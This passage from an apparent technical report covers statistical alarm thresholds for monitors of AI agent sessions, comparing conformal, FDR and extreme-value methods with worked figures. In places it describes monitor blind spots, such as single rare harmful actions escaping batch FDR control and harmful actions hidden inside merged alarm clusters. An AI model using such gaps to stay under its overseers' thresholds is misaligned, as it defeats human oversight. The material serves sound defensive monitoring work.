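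With 4,265 independent sessions, a company could loosen α, the allowed false-alarm rate, to 1 in 1,400. At 10,000 sessions a day, that allows up to seven false alarms daily, though the average would be between two and three. When the tail is heavy, the extra alarms may catch little. *agentnorm*'s developers tested it on artificial runs with heavy-tailed result sizes, planting one result in each run that was ten times its usual size. Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 1% to 20% increased the share of these runs caught from 5% to only 31%.

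Several agents can share one calibration set, but the guarantee then applies only to the group's overall false-alarm rate. If ten equally busy agents share a target of 1%, one can have a false-alarm rate of 10% while the other nine have no false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating each group separately where equal error rates matter. Doing this for each of ten agents at a target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 100,000 sessions in total. *agentnorm* pools measures that are comparable across agents, such as the amount of data returned. It does not pool the number of calls per run, because one agent may normally make three calls and another forty.

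The nonconform library can get more out of the same data. It can build the score several times, leaving out different sessions each time, so that every session can be used for calibration. This lowers the floor on the p-value, but the guarantee is no longer exact. Another option fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and can produce arbitrarily small p-values, but below the floor the operator is relying on the fitted curve, as with POT. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that this option is not conformal and has no guarantee for finite samples.

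While the record grows, the operator will probably watch the share of runs that the monitor flags. Testing for an increase in this share after every run creates additional false alarms. In simulations by *agentnorm*'s developers where the true share stayed at 1% for 10,000 runs, a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after each run, falsely detected an increase in 35% of cases. A test designed for continuous checking did so in 3% of cases, but it was slower to detect real changes. When the share doubled after 1,000 runs, it took a median of 1,460 more runs to detect the increase, compared with 781 for the standard test.

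### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A fixed α limits the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alarm. Reviewers may care more about the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The share is counted as zero when there are no alarms. An FDR of 10% corresponds roughly to 90% precision.

For a batch of m sessions, the standard way to keep the FDR at or below a target q is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most qk/m, and raises an alarm for the k sessions with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that a p-value threshold of t flags at most about tm harmless sessions. At t = qk/m, that is at most about qk false alarms, a share q of the k alarms.

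The threshold therefore depends on the batch. If many sessions look suspicious, k is large and the procedure raises alarms on weaker evidence. On a day with no harmful sessions, every alarm is false, so keeping the FDR at 10% means raising alarms on at most one such day in ten. The company's fixed α would give an average of one false alarm a day.

Conformal p-values depend on one another because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If the highest score in that set happens to be low, every new session looks more unusual than it should. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in controlling the false discovery rate (FDR). Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the FDR under this kind of dependence. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a whole batch is harmless,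 can raise too many false alarms. For large batches three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test designed to flag 5% of harmless batches flags 20.5% of them.

### Why rare harm defeats FDR control

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, studied how often the procedure finds anything. The kth smallest p-value has to be at most qk/m, but no conformal p-value is below 1/(n+1), so the procedure can raise k alarms only if

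1/(n+1) ≤ qk/m.

With 1,000 calibration units, a batch of 1,000 and q = 10%, k must be at least 10. If the batch contains ten anomalies that all score above every harmless unit, the procedure finds them all. If the batch contains only five such anomalies, the procedure finds 3% of them on average, and improving the score cannot raise that percentage.

The company is in a worse position. With 10,000 calibration sessions, a daily batch of 10,000 and q = 10%, the procedure raises either no alarms or at least ten. A single harmful session would almost never trigger an alarm, because at least nine other sessions that day would also need very small p-values. To flag that session alone, the company would need at least 99,999 calibration sessions, and the harmful session would need a more extreme score than nearly all of them.

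Published results look better partly because their test batches contain many more anomalies. Bates and colleagues tested a conformal procedure on credit-card fraud, with 2,000 calibration transactions and an FDR target of 20%. The average FDR was 19%, and the procedure found 68% of the frauds. But in their test batches one transaction in ten was fraudulent, compared with about one in 580 in the full dataset.

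Anomalies are also harder to detect in some datasets than in others. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate nonconform on sensor data from the space shuttle, where it found 99% of anomalies at an FDR of 18%. The shuttle data were by far the easiest of the eight datasets tested by Hennhöfer and Preisach. With 2,000 calibration units and batches of 100 containing five anomalies each, the procedure found 96% of the shuttle anomalies but only between 3% and 34% of those in the other seven datasets. Increasing the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 units hardly helped, because the scores did not separate the anomalies well enough from the most extreme harmless units.

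An unlucky calibration set can also push the FDR above its target. In one simulation with 1,000 calibration units and 50 anomalies in each batch of 1,000, the FDR exceeded its 10% target for 31% of calibration sets. A correction from Bates and colleagues, set for 90% confidence, cut that 31% to at most 2%, but it also cut the share of anomalies found from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration units, the correction lowered that share only from 61% to 48%.

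### Endless streams

Benjamini–Hochberg can't flag any session until the whole batch is complete. If the batch is a day of sessions, a harmful session may have finished hours before the alarm. Whether it is flagged also depends on the other sessions that day. In tests by Hennhöfer and Preisach, the chance of detecting the same anomaly with the same p-value fell from 22–33% in a batch of ten to 4–9% in a batch of 100, depending on the detector.

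Online procedures decide on each session as it arrives. *PAPRIKA* (2020) describes the common design. The monitor starts with a budget. Each test uses some of it, and each alarm, true or false, adds some back. The p-value threshold for the next session depends on how much is left. In LORD, one of the best-known procedures, the threshold depends on how long ago the recent alarms were. *SAFFRON* (2018) presents an adaptive version that estimates how much of the budget has been used on harmless sessions, which helps most when harmful sessions are common.

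When harm is rare, LORD's budget can run out before it raises any alarm. Until the first discovery, its thresholds can add up to no more than the starting budget, which can't exceed q. If q is 10% and the company has 10,000 calibration sessions, no p-value can be below 1 in 10,001, so at most 1,000 of those thresholds are high enough to allow an alarm. The company gets through 1,000 sessions in less than two and a half hours. If those thresholds are used up without an alarm, LORD can't raise one in any later session.

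A fixed α avoids this problem because it stays the same however many sessions the monitor has already checked. It is the safer choice for live monitoring with an expected rate of one harmful session in 10,000. FDR control is better suited to searching a batch in which harm is fairly common, such as the past sessions of accounts already under suspicion.

Online procedures also usually assume that p-values don't depend on earlier ones. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) cautions that their guarantees do not automatically extend to time series, where successive p-values are linked. Newer work such as *e-GAI* (2025) rebuilds LORD and SAFFRON around e-values, a different measure of evidence that handles dependence better. These versions still need calibration data. If a monitor is calibrated on only 10,000 harmless sessions and a new session scores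 higher than all of them, the ranks alone can't show whether such a score occurs once in 10,000 sessions or once in a million.

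## What changes when actions are bursty, rare and counted in whole numbers?

The methods so far assume that the company's 10,000 recorded sessions are independent and that scores can take any value. Logs of risky actions break both assumptions. An agent that tidies up a project might delete files in a dozen sessions in one afternoon and then in none for a month. Most sessions have no deletions, and the rest usually have one or two.

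### High scores that come in clusters

Suppose some harmless jobs launch several sessions at once, and all of these sessions get high scores. The company's record still has 200 sessions above u = 3.68, but they now come from 40 jobs that launched an average of five sessions each. The share of sessions above any score is unchanged, so the correct τ for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is still 21.5, but the company has less information for estimating it. If the sessions in a job have nearly equal scores, the record holds only 40 independent exceedances, and the standard error of the fitted ξ rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

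Clusters also change when false alarms arrive. The extremal index, θ, measures this effect. Ferreira (2018), in *Heuristic Tools for the Estimation of the Extremal Index*, defines it through the highest of n consecutive scores. For a high threshold x,

P(none of the n scores exceeds x) ≈ P(X ≤ x)^(nθ).

The extremal index θ is 1 for independent scores and falls as clusters grow, because 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster. At a threshold of τ = 21.5, 10,000 daily sessions produce an average of one false alarm a day, whether or not the alarms cluster. With five exceedances per cluster, θ = 0.2, and the chance of a day without false alarms is 0.9999^2,000, or 82%, compared with 37% for independent sessions. Most days therefore have no false alarms, and the others average five or six.

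### Finding the clusters

Runs declustering is the simplest way to identify clusters and estimate θ.

1. Choose a high threshold u and a run length r.
2. Go through the scores in order, and put two exceedances in the same cluster if fewer than r lower scores lie between them.
3. Estimate θ as the number of clusters divided by the number of exceedances.
4. Keep only the highest score in each cluster, and fit the GPD to those.

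After step 4, the curve describes clusters rather than sessions, so the company also has to replace N_u with the number of clusters. Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues (2026), in *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles*, applied these steps to simulated daily rainfall. With a run length of three days, they found an average cluster size of 1.7 days, so θ was about 0.6.

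A short run length splits one episode into several, while a long one joins unrelated episodes. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) provides statistical tests for checking a choice of r and u. Ferro and Segers (2003), in *Inference for clusters of extreme values*, avoid choosing r by estimating θ before they identify any clusters. In theory, a share 1 − θ of the gaps between exceedances are very short, and the rest follow an exponential distribution. If N is the number of exceedances and T_i is the number of steps from one exceedance to the next, then

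θ ≈ 2 × (Σ(T_i − 1))² / ((N − 1) × Σ(T_i − 1)(T_i − 2)).

Estimates above 1 count as 1. A simpler formula applies if no gap is longer than two steps. The longest gaps mark the breaks between clusters.

In the example, 160 of the 199 gaps lie inside clusters. If the sessions in a job are adjacent in the log, these gaps all equal 1 and add nothing to either sum. The other 39 gaps average about 250 steps. If they are exponentially distributed, the numerator is about 190 million and the denominator about 970 million, so θ ≈ 0.2, which is the correct value. If the jobs ran on a fixed schedule, the long gaps would all be equal and the estimate would double to about 0.4. Agents could easily run on such a schedule, because many of their tasks start automatically.

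Clusters can also be hard to see in a busy log. At 10,000 sessions a day, a new session starts about every nine seconds, so if one user starts two sessions an hour apart, about 400 others start between them. The company should therefore look for clusters within each user's or agent's log.

Estimates of θ from short records are rough. Ferreira simulated series of 100 values with a true θ of 0.5. In one set of tests, the typical error was 0.13 for the runs method and 0.28 for the Ferro–Segers method. The runs method had an advantage that an operator would not have, because its run length was chosen to suit the simulated process.

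Scores can be dependent even when the true θ is 1. As *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes* (2015) explains, θ describes the limit at extremely high thresholds, and some processes with strong dependence have a limit of 1. Reviewers need to know the cluster size at the threshold they use.

### Calibrating on windows or whole trajectories

Conformal methods can handle bursts without estimating θ if the operator calibrates on whole trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of steps in one run. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves such a guarantee for agents that use tools. The trajectories must be exchangeable, but each action may depend on everything earlier in the same trajectory.

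Using each trajectory's highest score, as in the previous section, also requires far less data than dividing α among the steps. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes both approaches for a monitor of image generators. With 100 calls per session and the company's usual target, dividing α requires about a million harmless sessions, while using the highest score requires 9,999.

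A single threshold for the whole trajectory works less well if scores normally rise as a session goes on, because the monitor then has little chance of raising an early alarm. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a time-varying threshold for robot controllers. The average successful run sets its shape, the spread at each moment sets its width, and a conformal quantile sets its overall height.

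Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, measured what happens when an operator calibrates on windows instead. Their agent schedules engine maintenance. A separate model reads a window of 30 operating cycles and predicts how many cycles the engine has left. An engine's remaining life can't rise and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle it runs, so the monitor compares each prediction with the last k it accepted. If a prediction doesn't fit, the monitor passes the decision to a person.

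Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor also affects its own future scores. When it rejects a harmless window, that window doesn't enter the history, so the next windows face an outdated comparison and may fail too. With a target of 5%, the monitor flagged these shares of clean windows from 100 engines:

| Predictions remembered (k) | Calibrated on windows | Calibrated on trajectories |
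|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

At k = 5, window calibration produced nearly three times the intended rate, and one engine in ten lost at least a third of its windows. But at k = 30, it met the target. An operator can't predict which will happen from the window scores alone, because the rate depends on how one rejection leads to the next.

To calibrate on trajectories, Arunkumar and colleagues replay the whole monitor on each clean engine and multiply the window thresholds by increasing factors. They choose the smallest factor that keeps the average share of flagged windows within 5%, after adding one imaginary engine with every window flagged. This extra engine makes the guarantee hold for finite samples, but it also requires at least 19 real ones. Loosening a threshold can occasionally increase later flags, so for each factor they use the highest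 share found at that factor or any larger one.

The higher thresholds let more attacks through. In simulations of engines run until failure, trajectory calibration cut the average share of clean windows flagged from 9.8% to 3.3%, but the share of healthy windows in which a hidden attacker could trigger unnecessary maintenance rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

The 5% target limits the average share of windows flagged per engine, so one healthy engine can still raise several alarms. If any alarm stops the agent, the company should calibrate on the highest score instead. If the company updates its list of familiar addresses only from sessions that passed, an early false alarm would make later sessions look less familiar, so it should also replay its whole monitor.

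### Merging nearby alarms

Reviewers often investigate a cluster of alarms as one case, so the alarm budget can count clusters. In the example, one false alarm a day means one false cluster every five days. If reviewers can handle one cluster a day, the company can replace α with α/θ, which is 5 in 10,000. This lowers τ from 21.5 to 12.6, so the monitor can also catch harmful sessions that score between the two. *Modeling All Exceedances Above a Threshold Using an Extremal Dependence Structure* (2008) uses θ the same way in the peaks-over-threshold formula for river floods.

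The lower threshold is correct only if clusters at that level contain five alarms on average. Healy and colleagues note that clusters in environmental data tend to get smaller as events become more extreme. If clusters above 12.6 averaged only two alarms, the company would get 2.5 false clusters a day.

In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, Singh (2026) tested a budget of this kind on 350 US shares. The model raised an alert when it predicted that, within ten trading days, a statistical test would start flagging a share's price as accelerating abnormally. Singh merged alerts for the same share that came within five days of each other into a cluster, so alerts on five consecutive days used one unit of the budget instead of five. A cluster was false if the test did not start flagging the share in the next ten trading days.

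| Budget (false clusters per share per year) | Actual, small balanced training set | Episodes detected | Actual, full training set | Episodes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 1.16 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 1.51 | 25.1% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 1.84 | 40.5% |

One false cluster per share per year comes to about 1.4 per trading day across 350 shares. Singh chose the thresholds on earlier data, and the scores were distributed differently in the test period. The model trained on all the data produced more than twice as many false clusters as the smallest budget allowed, so merging alone doesn't keep a monitor within its limit.

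Commercial monitoring software merges alarms too. Dynatrace's *Best practices for avoiding overalerting* (2026) explains that a problem stays open until five consecutive samples are back within the threshold, which is runs declustering with r = 5. Dynatrace also suggests opening a problem only when three of any five samples exceed the threshold. If each sample had an independent 1% chance of exceeding it, this would happen in about one in 100,000 groups of five. Harmless bursts meet this rule much more often. A single harmful action, such as a deletion, never meets it, so the rule is better suited to monitoring a fluctuating workload than to catching one-off actions.

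Merging can also hide a harmful action that happens while a harmless case is open, especially if a reviewer has already dismissed the case. The company can reduce this risk by merging only alarms from the same agent about the same kind of action, and by reopening a case when a much higher score arrives.

### Actions that have never happened

Suppose none of the 10,000 harmless sessions changed another user's permissions. The true rate, p, could still be above zero. The previous section's sample-size formula for 95% confidence, which Gao also uses, gives an upper bound on p when solved for the rate instead of the number of independent sessions, n:

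p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If no permission changes occur in 10,000 normal sessions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on their rate at about 3 in 10,000. At 10,000 sessions a day, an alarm on every permission change could therefore produce up to about three false alarms a day on average.

A z-score doesn't help here because the mean and standard deviation are both zero. Even after one permission change in 10,000 sessions, the standard deviation is only 0.01 and the next change has a z-score of about 100. Any usual multiplier would therefore flag every change, which is the same as alarming on any change without the formula. Estimating σ and ξ for a GPD requires a range of exceedances, and here there are none. The conformal method still gives a threshold, which is zero, so any permission change triggers an alarm, with an average false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 10,001.

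An alternative is to count actions over a longer window. Dynatrace recommends totalling failed logins over 60 minutes, and its example raises an alarm above 500. This works for attacks with many similar actions but can miss a single serious one. If one session in 5,000 normally changes permissions once, the company expects 14 changes a week. A fifteenth looks normal even if it is harmful, and a weekly count may reveal a problem days too late.

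Pooling agents increases n without adding delay. If twenty agents each have 500 clean sessions, the upper bound is 0.6% for each agent alone and 0.03% for the pool. As with a shared calibration set, though, the pooled bound covers only the group's average, so the agents need to be alike. Healy and colleagues fitted four simulated climates separately and averaged some of the estimates only after finding that they were similar. The company can't run this check on actions nobody has seen, so it has to judge from the agents' tools and tasks whether pooling makes sense.

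Once an action has happened a few times, the company can monitor the gaps between occurrences. If permission changes average 5,000 sessions apart and don't cluster, about 1% of gaps will be 50 sessions or shorter. An alarm on gaps this short would give a false alarm about once every 50 days and could catch two changes made within about seven minutes of each other. It can't catch the first change, and harmless retries would keep setting it off unless the company measures the gaps between clusters instead.

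For a short list of serious actions, a fixed rule is better than any of these. The monitor sends the first occurrence of each action to a reviewer, or the agent has to get approval before it acts. If the company watches 200 kinds of action, first-use alarms can't exceed 200 in total, however many sessions it runs. The list has to be limited, so web addresses would be a poor choice because agents visit new pages all the time. For actions that are hard to reverse, the company may want to require approval every time, and it can then use the rule of three to estimate how many requests to expect.

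### Counts with many ties

The GPD describes continuous values, while counts of rare actions are mostly 0, 1 or 2. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, adapt the GPD by assigning each whole number the probability that the continuous curve gives to the interval above it:

P(X − u = k, given X ≥ u) = S(k) − S(k + 1), where S(k) = (1 + ξk/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The chance that a session's count is at least u + k is then the share of sessions at or above u, multiplied by S(k). The company sets the alarm at the smallest count for which this chance is at most α.

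Hitz and colleagues compared this with the continuous GPD on heavy-tailed scores (ξ = 0.5) rounded down to whole numbers. In each of 500 runs, they drew 8,000 scores, fitted each model to the roughly 700 that were 2 or more, and estimated the probability of an event with a true rate of about 1 in 10,000.

| Model | Average estimate | 90% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete GPD | 1.0 in 10,000 | 86% |
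| Continuous GPD with a half-unit correction | 0.4 in 10,000 | 20% |
| Continuous GPD | 79 in 10,000 | 83% |

The uncorrected GPD fails because many scores exactly equal u. The curve's height there is 1/σ, so the program can keep improving the apparent fit by shrinking σ towards zero. The uncorrected GPD's intervals usually contain the true value only because they are extremely wide. The half-unit correction stops σ from shrinking towards zero but underestimates the tail, so it would set τ too low.

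Ties matter much less for large counts. The discrete GPD and the continuous GPD with the half-unit correction gave nearly identical results for the frequencies of common words in a British corpus, where the fitted σ was about 22. Only the discrete GPD fitted the lengths of French words with at least 15 letters, where σ was about 1.4. The company could therefore use the corrected continuous GPD for total tool calls, which often run into the hundreds, and the discrete GPD for deletions per session.

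Ties also leave fewer choices of u, as *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) discusses. If 5% of sessions delete one file and 1% delete more, the company can fit the top 6% or the top 1%, but nothing in between.

### Separating whether from how often

The many sessions with no deletions don't affect a discrete GPD fitted above u, except through the share of sessions that reach u. They do distort a model fitted to all the counts. A two-part model avoids this by estimating separately whether the action occurs and how often it occurs when it does:

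P(X > x) = P(X > 0) × P(X > x, given X > 0).

If 5% of sessions delete files, a target of 1 in 10,000 overall becomes 1 in 500 among the sessions that delete something. The company can fit the second part to its 500 sessions with deletions, so the 9,500 zeros don't influence the fitted tail. It still has no more data about the tail than before, since only one of those 500 sessions should exceed the correct threshold. The two parts can also have different causes. The type of task may determine whether an agent deletes anything, while the size of the project determines how many files.

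A zero-inflated model is similar but allows some zeros to come from sessions that could have included the action. Ahmad and Arshad (2024), in *New flexible versions of extended generalized Pareto distribution for count data*, tried the common zero-inflated negative binomial on insurance complaints (48% zeros) and visits to doctors (42% zeros). It fitted the low and middle counts well but not the upper tail, where an alarm threshold lies. Their alternative combines extra zeros with a discrete GPD tail and fits all the counts at once, so it needs no u. This is useful when ties make u hard to choose, but it means ordinary sessions also influence the tail estimate.

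### When a Poisson or negative binomial limit is enough

A Poisson distribution suits events that occur independently at a steady rate. It has only one parameter, the mean, so a small record can be enough to fit it. Its variance equals its mean, so comparing the variance and mean of the recorded counts is a quick check on the fit. If the variance is clearly larger, a negative binomial distribution allows for the extra variation.

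Suppose an agent changes permissions twice a day on average, and the company wants a false alarm on at most one day in 1,000. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the alarm should go off above 8 changes, which happens on about one day in 4,200. If they instead follow a negative binomial distribution with a variance of 6, 2.6% of days exceed 8 changes, which is 26 times the target. Meeting the target then requires a threshold of 17.

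A negative binomial tail falls roughly exponentially, so this limit also fails when the counts have a power-law tail. In tests by Hitz and colleagues, the negative binomial fitted the lengths of long French words about as well as the discrete GPD did, but it failed on British word frequencies, where ξ was 0.88. The power law drawn through the *TraceLab* percentiles has almost the same ξ. A negative binomial limit is therefore reasonable for permission changes per day if they don't depend on session length, but risky for any action that an agent repeats more often as its session grows.

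## Which method keeps its promised false-alarm rate in direct tests?

The worked example compares the three methods under the same conditions, with 10,000 recorded sessions and a target of 1 false alarm in 10,000. The table shows false alarms per 10,000 harmless sessions, which is one day's traffic. The last column gives the range of false alarms for 90% of the sets of sessions the company might have recorded.

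| Rule | Promised | Actual, on average | Range for 90% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 13.5 | about 150 | 100 to 190 |
| GPD fitted to the top 200 scores | 1 | about 1.3 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Conformal (highest recorded score) | at most 1, on average | 1 | 0.05 to 3 |

The three-standard-deviation rule misses its promise on practically every record. A longer record would only narrow the range around the wrong value.

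The GPD and conformal thresholds do equally badly in unlucky cases, where the true false-alarm rate is about 3 in 10,000. At the other extreme, the conformal threshold can be much further above the correct value than the GPD threshold. But a pure power law is the GPD's best case, while the conformal row would be the same for any continuous distribution of scores.

The conformal range narrows quickly at looser targets. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting image services that secretly swap their model, calculates the range for 10,000 calibration scores. At a target of 0.1%, the true false-alarm rate is between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of calibration sets.

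### Tests at 1% and 0.1%

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal and ordinary thresholds on email. Three language models scored messages for signs of phishing or spam, and the target false-alarm rate was 1%. The ordinary threshold was set on a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails, and the conformal one on a separate set of 2,000. Both were then tested on 3,911 new legitimate emails.

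| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, conformal | Caught, ordinary | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the target for all three models. Two common ways of recalibrating the scores changed nothing for Claude or GPT-4o, because these methods can't separate emails with the same score.

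The 4.0% false-alarm rate with Claude's scores is too far above the target to be chance. A threshold that flags 4% of legitimate emails should have flagged about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, compared with 17 at the target rate. The ordinary rule probably also flagged emails whose score exactly equalled the threshold. If so, much of the conformal rule's advantage here comes from handling ties correctly. Both rules met the target with BERT's finer scores. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threshold chosen with hindsight could match the conformal one.

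Coarse scores are also why GPT-4o caught so little, since the next available threshold was far stricter than the target required. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomised GPT-4o answers per email, they got 105 distinct scores, and the conformal threshold caught 73% with 0.5% false alarms.

They also recalibrated BERT on random subsets of the 2,000 emails. The false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% at every subset size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 points with 1,000.

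The most useful measurements for peaks-over-threshold come from Asadi (2026), *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*. For each of seven public datasets, he fitted a mixture of bell curves to 60% of the normal records and scored every record by how improbable it was under the mixture. He then set the threshold using a GPD fitted to the training records' scores and tested it on the other normal records. The false-alarm rates are averages over five random splits.

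| Dataset | Features per record | Training records (approx.) | Actual rate, target 1% | Actual rate, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 33,900 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 57,100 | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 6 | 6,600 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 27,400 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 5,900 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite | 36 | 3,000 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 3,000 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

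On the first five datasets, POT's false-alarm rate was within 14% of the 1% target. With a 0.1% target, the rate ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 times the target, but some of that variation is noise because the target allowed only about four false alarms per split in the smaller test sets. The threshold failed badly on the last two datasets, and on Optdigits the false-alarm rate was twelve times the 0.1% target.

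Asadi blames the mixture model, which becomes less accurate as the number of features grows. Reusing the training records probably made this worse, so an operator who fits a GPD should calibrate it on separate data, as conformal methods require.

Asadi's study doesn't show whether POT beats an empirical percentile, because it names the percentile as a baseline but gives no results for it. The test also never required POT to extrapolate. Even 3,000 records leave three above the 0.1% level, so both targets lie within the range of the data. At 1% the two methods can hardly differ. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits POT to scores above the 98th percentile (u) and sets the target false-alarm rate (α) at 1%, so about half of the fitted excesses lie above the final threshold. It uses the plain percentile instead when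 fewer than 30 scores exceed u.

Stock-market losses are a harder test because they have heavy tails and large losses cluster in volatile periods. Banks estimate the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days, which is the same problem as setting τ. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, tested several methods on 1,751 trading days of a US market index. Over that period, losses should exceed a correct 1% threshold on about 17 or 18 days.

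| Threshold | Without correction | Sliding-window conformal | Conformal, recent days weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of the last 500 days | 1.83% | 1.71% | 0.86% |
| Volatility model (GARCH-t) | 1.94% | 0.97% | 0.86% |

The ordinary conformal correction hardly helped the percentile rule, because calm and volatile days are not exchangeable. The correction worked with the volatility model, which raises its forecast after turbulent days and so leaves errors that are more alike over time. Giving recent days more weight also fixed the percentile rule, but raised its average threshold by 45%. An agent monitor could copy the volatility model by comparing each session with what is usual for that agent and task before calibrating.

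A method can exceed even a loose false-alarm target when new data differ from the calibration set. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026) ranked images against only four calibration scores, in the style of conformal p-values. The target rate was 20%, but 34% of normal images triggered an alarm after noise was added.

### Below the conformal floor

When the target false-alarm rate α is below 1/(n+1), where n is the number of recorded scores, none of those scores is high enough to serve as a conformal threshold. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) uses a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to set thresholds for these smaller values of α, and allows for errors in the fit.

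1. Score a separate calibration set, as in the split conformal method, and fit a GPD to the scores above u.
2. Divide α into two parts, α₁ and α₂, usually about α/2 each.
3. Use the fit to build a confidence interval, at level 1 − α₂, for the score that harmless units exceed with probability α₁. Set τ to the upper end of that interval.

A new harmless score can then exceed τ only if the confidence interval missed the true value, which happens with probability at most α₂, or the score exceeded the true value, which happens with probability α₁. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α. This bound holds only if the interval contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level.

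Pasche and colleagues designed this method for forecasts. Their score measures how far an outcome exceeds a predicted upper limit, and an outcome above the corrected limit corresponds to a false alarm. They simulated heavy-tailed data with ξ between 0.1 and 1/3, using calibration set sizes of 1,000, 3,163 and 10,000 and target false-alarm rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. They ran 100 simulations for each calibration set size and set u at the 95th percentile.

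The ordinary conformal method gave infinite limits in most of these cases, so a monitor using them would never raise an alarm. Using the GPD's best estimate of τ, without an interval, produced too many exceedances, particularly with small calibration sets and strict targets. One reason is that setting τ too low adds more false alarms than setting it too high by the same amount removes. In the worked example, a threshold 5 too low gives 2.2 false alarms a day and one 5 too high gives 0.5, which average 1.4 instead of 1. This is also why the GPD in the first table averages more than one false alarm a day even though its curve has the right shape.

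The three kinds of confidence interval did much better:

- **Profile likelihood** takes all the thresholds that remain plausible given the data, which lets the interval stretch further upwards than downwards. With correct underlying forecasts, it met the target in every scenario. But the calculation often broke down with little data. At the strictest target it failed in up to 85% of runs with 1,000 calibration scores, at most 2% with 3,163 and none with 10,000.
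- **The bootstrap** refits the GPD to many random resamples of the scores. It always gave a finite threshold but slightly exceeded the target rate at the strictest levels.
- **The delta method** uses a quick bell-curve approximation for the error in τ. It also slightly exceeded the strictest targets and was unstable with small calibration sets.

Pasche and colleagues recommend the profile likelihood method, with the bootstrap as a fallback. When a neural network supplied the forecasts, the profile likelihood method slightly missed the target in one case, which used 10,000 calibration scores and an α of 1 in 100,000.

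All three versions set the threshold too high at looser targets, especially on bell-curve data. In the worked example, the correct threshold for a target of 1 in 100,000 is 46, but with the company's 200 exceedances, the delta method would typically put it near 180. The company would then get a false alarm about every 20 months instead of every ten days, and would miss every harmful session that scores between 46 and 180.

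Pasche and colleagues tested their method on the river Aare in Switzerland, using ten years of daily flows for calibration and the next 38 for testing. They weighted the calibration days by season, since floods are more common in summer. Their method stayed within its target for every forecasting model, while the ordinary conformal method either gave infinite limits or let through too many exceedances at moderately strict levels. At 1 in 1,000, the 38 years should contain about 14 exceedances, enough for a rough check. At 1 in 10,000, the strictest level, they should contain only 1.4, so the result there is weak evidence.

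### Comparisons that don't check the rate

Most published comparisons of threshold rules rank them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of anomalies detected. F1 rises with the number of anomalies in the benchmark, and a threshold can have a high F1 at almost any false-alarm rate.

*ContraLog* (2026), a study of anomalies in computer logs, shows how much the two aims can differ. On its three datasets, the thresholds with the best F1 lay between the 96.1st and 97.9th percentiles of normal training scores. A monitor with such a threshold would flag about 2% to 4% of harmless units, or 210 to 390 false alarms a day for the company.

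The same problem affects an early comparison that favoured extreme value theory. Davis, Raina and Jagannathan (2019), in *LSTM-Based Anomaly Detection*, trained a neural network to predict seven kinds of data, including taxi demand, road traffic and heartbeats, and looked for unusually large prediction errors. They compared a bell-curve threshold, a POT threshold and Tukey's rule, which raises an alarm above

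τ = Q3 + 3 × (Q3 − Q1),

where Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles. Like the MAD, these describe the middle of the data. In the worked example, Tukey's rule gives τ = 3.05 and about 350 false alarms a day.

POT's F1 was at least as high as the bell-curve rule's on all eleven series, and Tukey's rule scored higher than POT only on the heartbeats. But Davis and colleagues tuned the bell-curve threshold to maximise F1 on labelled data, and chose POT's α so that it caught every labelled anomaly in the starting data. Neither rule had to keep a false-alarm rate fixed in advance, and the results don't include false-alarm rates. Their evidence that the tails follow a GPD is also weak, because they rejected the GPD only when the p-value was below 0.001. At the usual 0.05, they would have rejected it on four of the seven datasets.

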